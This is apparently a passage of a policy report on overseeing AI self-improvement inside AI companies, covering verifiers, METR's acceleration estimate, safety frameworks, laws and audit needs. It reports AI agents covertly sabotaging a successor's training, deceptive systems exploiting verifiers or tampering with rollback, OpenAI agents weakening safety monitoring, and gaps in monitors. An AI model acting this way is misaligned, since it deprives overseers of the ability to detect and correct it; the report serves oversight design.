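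Wang and Qi's rule requires measuring the automated verifier's strength but not the human reviewer's. An operator could measure both by occasionally adding a known bad change to the review queue and blocking its release whatever the reviewer decides. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. It makes sense to reserve human review for weight updates, edits to the verifier and new permissions, and to keep changes awaiting review out of use however long they wait.

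### Systems that try to get past the checks

Wang and Qi explicitly exclude adversarial and misaligned agents, so their rule addresses honest mistakes. Both of its conditions are less reassuring if a system is deliberately deceptive. A verifier that rarely errs on ordinary attempts may do much worse on changes designed to exploit its errors. A stored copy is useful only if it predates the problem, and a system that behaved well for long enough could carry a hidden fault into every copy the operator still has. The system might also tamper with the rollback procedure, which is why Pu and colleagues recommend keeping recovery authority where a candidate cannot change it.

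They also cite tests in which AI agents covertly sabotaged the training of a successor model. Some attacks succeeded without lowering performance on the assigned task, so an operator who rolled back changes only when the task score fell would have had no reason to undo them. Monitors caught more attacks when they could read the agents' reasoning, but still missed some.

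## Overseeing self-improvement inside AI companies

An AI company whose models help to build their successors resembles a very large and loose self-improvement loop. The candidate is the next model, or a change to the code, data or training methods behind it. The updater is the research organisation, including its people and AI agents, and the verifier is benchmarks, automated reviewers and staff judgement combined. People still choose the goals and decide what to release, so the loop isn't closed, but the models already do much of the work in between.

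### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reach production and that the company can trace to Claude. It may be slightly low because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

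A count of lines doesn't show who made the decisions, so in September 2026 the company published a second measure, which rates research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. That share had been under 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous.

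*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal work records and messages. Claude investigated how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The figure is therefore a model's judgment of its own model family, and it should be checked against human labels, as any other verifier's output should be.

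OpenAI measures the time its agents spend working. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to a company post quoted by Fortune (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, including the time of any subagents that an agent starts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The ratio is therefore about 25 agent-hours for each human workday. Running time counts equally whether or not the agent makes progress. Agent-workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months, according to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026).

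In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), added measures of the research process and its outputs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

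Anthropic's results are similarly uneven. In one test, Claude must make the training code for a small model run faster while still passing fixed checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. To test judgement, which is harder to measure, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

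### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

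METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
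| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

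METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, other factors alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but is much less sure about the 80%. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

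Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could still disclose that material had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

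The access was still far better than outsiders usually get. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that what the public knows about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's central finding seems fairly solid as a statement about benchmark scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the redactions prevent anyone else from estimating it more precisely.

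### Why these figures don't show what is being optimised

Suppose two companies each report that AI writes 80% of their code and leads 26% of their research. At one company, sealed tests decide which changes stay, and people approve every edit to those tests. At the other, a model judge decides, and the company's agents are allowed to rewrite the judge's instructions. The second company is in far more danger of a change that nobody notices, but the published figures don't show this difference.

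All these measures track how much work AI does or how fast scores rise. If agents began to exploit a gap in an internal benchmark, the share of code they wrote would stay the same, and their running time might well go up. METR's estimate comes closest to measuring a result, but it relies on an index of proxy scores. A company that selected its training methods on similar benchmarks would raise the index through the winner's curse alone. METR describes the link between the index and wider ability as uncertain.

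According to Anthropic figures reported by IT之家, one monitor checked over a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to a person. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many bad actions. A test with planted bad actions would show which.

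Bot Mutiny reports that, in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work.

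### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that treats automated AI research as a source of serious risk. The companies revise these frameworks often (Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by November 2026), so anyone relying on a threshold should check the latest version. The OpenAI entries below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind entries come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

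| Company | Thresholds | Main safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI dramatically accelerates research; the August 2026 risk report used a factor of two as its yardstick | Published risk reports, with outside review of the section on automated research | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | High: AI is worth a strong mid-career research engineer to every researcher. Critical: AI research is fully automated, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: strong security. Critical: development stops until adequate safeguards exist | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
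| Google DeepMind | Acceleration: AI has substantially sped up progress. Automation: AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies |

All three frameworks set their thresholds by what AI can do or how much research speeds up. None depends on whether an AI system can edit the tests that judge it, although that would be much easier to check. Under all three, the company that wants to use the model also decides whether it has crossed a threshold.

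Anthropic's August report shows how hard such a decision can be. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

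In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the company seems to have passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). An earlier METR review, in May (METR, 2026), had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

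The difference between 1.97 and 2 does not matter for safety. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so two honest people could easily place the same company on opposite sides of the threshold. A framework would be easier to enforce if it also had triggers that someone can check directly, such as the first time an agent changes an evaluation without a person's approval.

### Laws that reach internal use

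Most AI rules apply when a company releases a product, but a model may help build its successor for months before release, or may never leave the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, also covers internal use. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

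As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It will take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over them a year later. The Act's duties depend mainly on a company placing a model on the market, so a company could argue that they don't cover a model it uses only for its own research. Companies can sign a code of practice to show compliance. The code goes further, and signatories are expected to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including the risk of losing control of it.

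These laws mostly require companies to write down their own procedures, follow them and report what goes wrong. They don't require anyone to measure how often a verifier is wrong or to record which model helped to train which, so a company could comply fully and still not know what its development process is selecting for.

### Separating routine development from loops that need more

If companies had to apply strict controls to every use of AI in research, they would ignore the rule or stop the research. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has started an initiative on this problem. Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

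It is sensible to look at configurations, because the same model can be fairly safe in one and dangerous in another. The evidence from smaller loops suggests where to draw the line between routine development and work that needs stronger safeguards. An engineer who asks a model for a faster kernel, reads the result and merges it is doing routine development. The case for stronger safeguards grows when accepted changes feed into the next round without a person's approval, and grows again when the system can change its updater or verifier. Changes to the weights of a model that will do later research also warrant stronger safeguards.

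Ginns and colleagues propose a similar distinction. Before a project starts, researchers sort the expected actions into tiers by risk. Routine work runs at full speed, but changes to a successor's training or evaluations need a written justification and human approval. This resembles the rule for unattended changes that Wang and Qi drew from a much smaller platform.

The rest of their design is meant to make the tiers hold:

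- The research model can act only through a gateway, which is ordinary software and not an AI model. It allows only approved operations, can stop any of them, and copies its log to a place outside the company.
- One monitor from the same company checks every action. A second monitor, from a different company, must approve everything that isn't routine.
- The second monitor reports to an external panel. Any monitor can freeze a run, but only a person from that panel can restart it.
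- A person must approve the creation or promotion of each successor model.

Ginns and colleagues tested this against five imagined incidents based on behaviour seen in real experiments, and judged that it would have stopped three before they took effect. This was a paper exercise, so it can't show how often the monitors would fail in practice. A second company's monitor may also be less independent than it looks, since model judges from different families can accept the same wrong answers. The gateway is the most convincing part, because it doesn't depend on any model's honesty or judgement. The second monitor would probably be the hardest part to arrange, because it would let a competitor's model see a company's most valuable research.

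### What an outside auditor would need to see

Public figures on automation can tell an auditor where to look. To judge whether the process is safe, the auditor needs evidence about the verifier, the updater and the lineage:

| Part | What the auditor needs to see | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The tests and judges that decide which changes stay, with their error rates against a trusted reference | How often does a bad change get through? |
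| Verifier | Results on sealed tests that the auditor holds, for the same versions as the internal scores | Do the gains appear on a test nobody has optimised for? |
| Verifier | Every change to a test, threshold or judge's instructions, with its proposer and approver | Has the standard moved, and who moved it? |
| Updater | A list of what agents can change without a person's approval, checked against their real permissions | Can the system alter how it produces or selects later changes? |
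| Updater | Trials of the old and new updaters from the same starting point | Has the updater improved at the intended objective, or only at raising scores? |
| Updater | Results from planting known bad actions in front of monitors and human reviewers | Would anyone notice if an agent tampered with the process? |
| Lineage | A family tree of models, including unreleased ones, with the data and code each contributed to the next | If one model has a fault, which others may have inherited it? |
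| Lineage | Safety results for each generation beside those of a frozen ancestor | Which limits have weakened over time? |
| Lineage | Stored versions, and the results of a practice recovery | Can the company return to a safe version and trace what came from the bad one? |

The auditor should choose the samples and run some of the tests, because a company that selects the evidence can report accurately on its best-run project and leave out the others. The logs must also come from systems that the agents can't edit.

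METR's access covered a little of this list. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of what it received, which included training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews. Brinsa notes that METR also learned when each internal model became available to most staff, basic lineage information that outsiders rarely get. But METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. It had less need to test the verifiers because it was measuring acceleration, but an audit of what the company is optimising would need hands-on access.

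Companies have legitimate reasons to protect some of this material, since details of a training method could help a competitor or a thief, but an auditor doesn't have to publish it. A regulator could receive the full report in confidence, while the public receives the conclusions and a list of what the company withheld. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would be a clear improvement, particularly if the evaluators could report a serious problem without the company's permission.

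*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking some broader figures that would also help: how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert oversight. The last is the most relevant to safety, but the count could rise because detection improved, so an auditor would have to read it alongside the results from planted actions.

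### Doubts about the concept and the pace

Some critics think the term "self-improvement" misdescribes what is happening. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is supposed to be. Today's agents are many copies of the same trained model, working on tasks that software can grade. Developers train models heavily on such tasks, which explains their progress in coding and mathematics. He argues that this progress doesn't show that they are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He expects a closed loop to behave like a microphone held up to its own speaker unless it has varied input and some way to change direction.

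He cites an experiment in which models tackled research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The models managed the engineering but did not abandon approaches that were plainly failing. Anthropic reports a very different result from a project in which agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Both results fit Salvaggio's distinction between work that software can score and work that needs judgement.

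Salvaggio's argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of an imminent intelligence explosion, but it is less reassuring about oversight. A company can select on a flawed score without any single system having a "self", and the failures in small loops came from systems that were far from fully autonomous. If models improve mainly at what software can check, the choice of checks matters even more. Salvaggio also describes METR's study as commissioned by Anthropic and stresses METR's close ties to the industry. METR took no payment, but it depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions.

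Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a different doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They argue that people and organisations adapt slowly, and that this will affect the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

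Part of this argument follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also cites. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work fifty times faster, the whole job gets done only 4.6 times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. Even if the 80% took no time, the job would get done only five times faster. At Anthropic, part of the remaining work is people reviewing code, which the company describes as a new bottleneck.

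This kind of limit is somewhat reassuring about speed, but it puts pressure on oversight. When human review slows a company down, the obvious way to go faster is to review less or let a model do it. Anthropic already has Claude check proposed changes to its code before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, but would have caught about a third, which makes Claude useful as a second reviewer.
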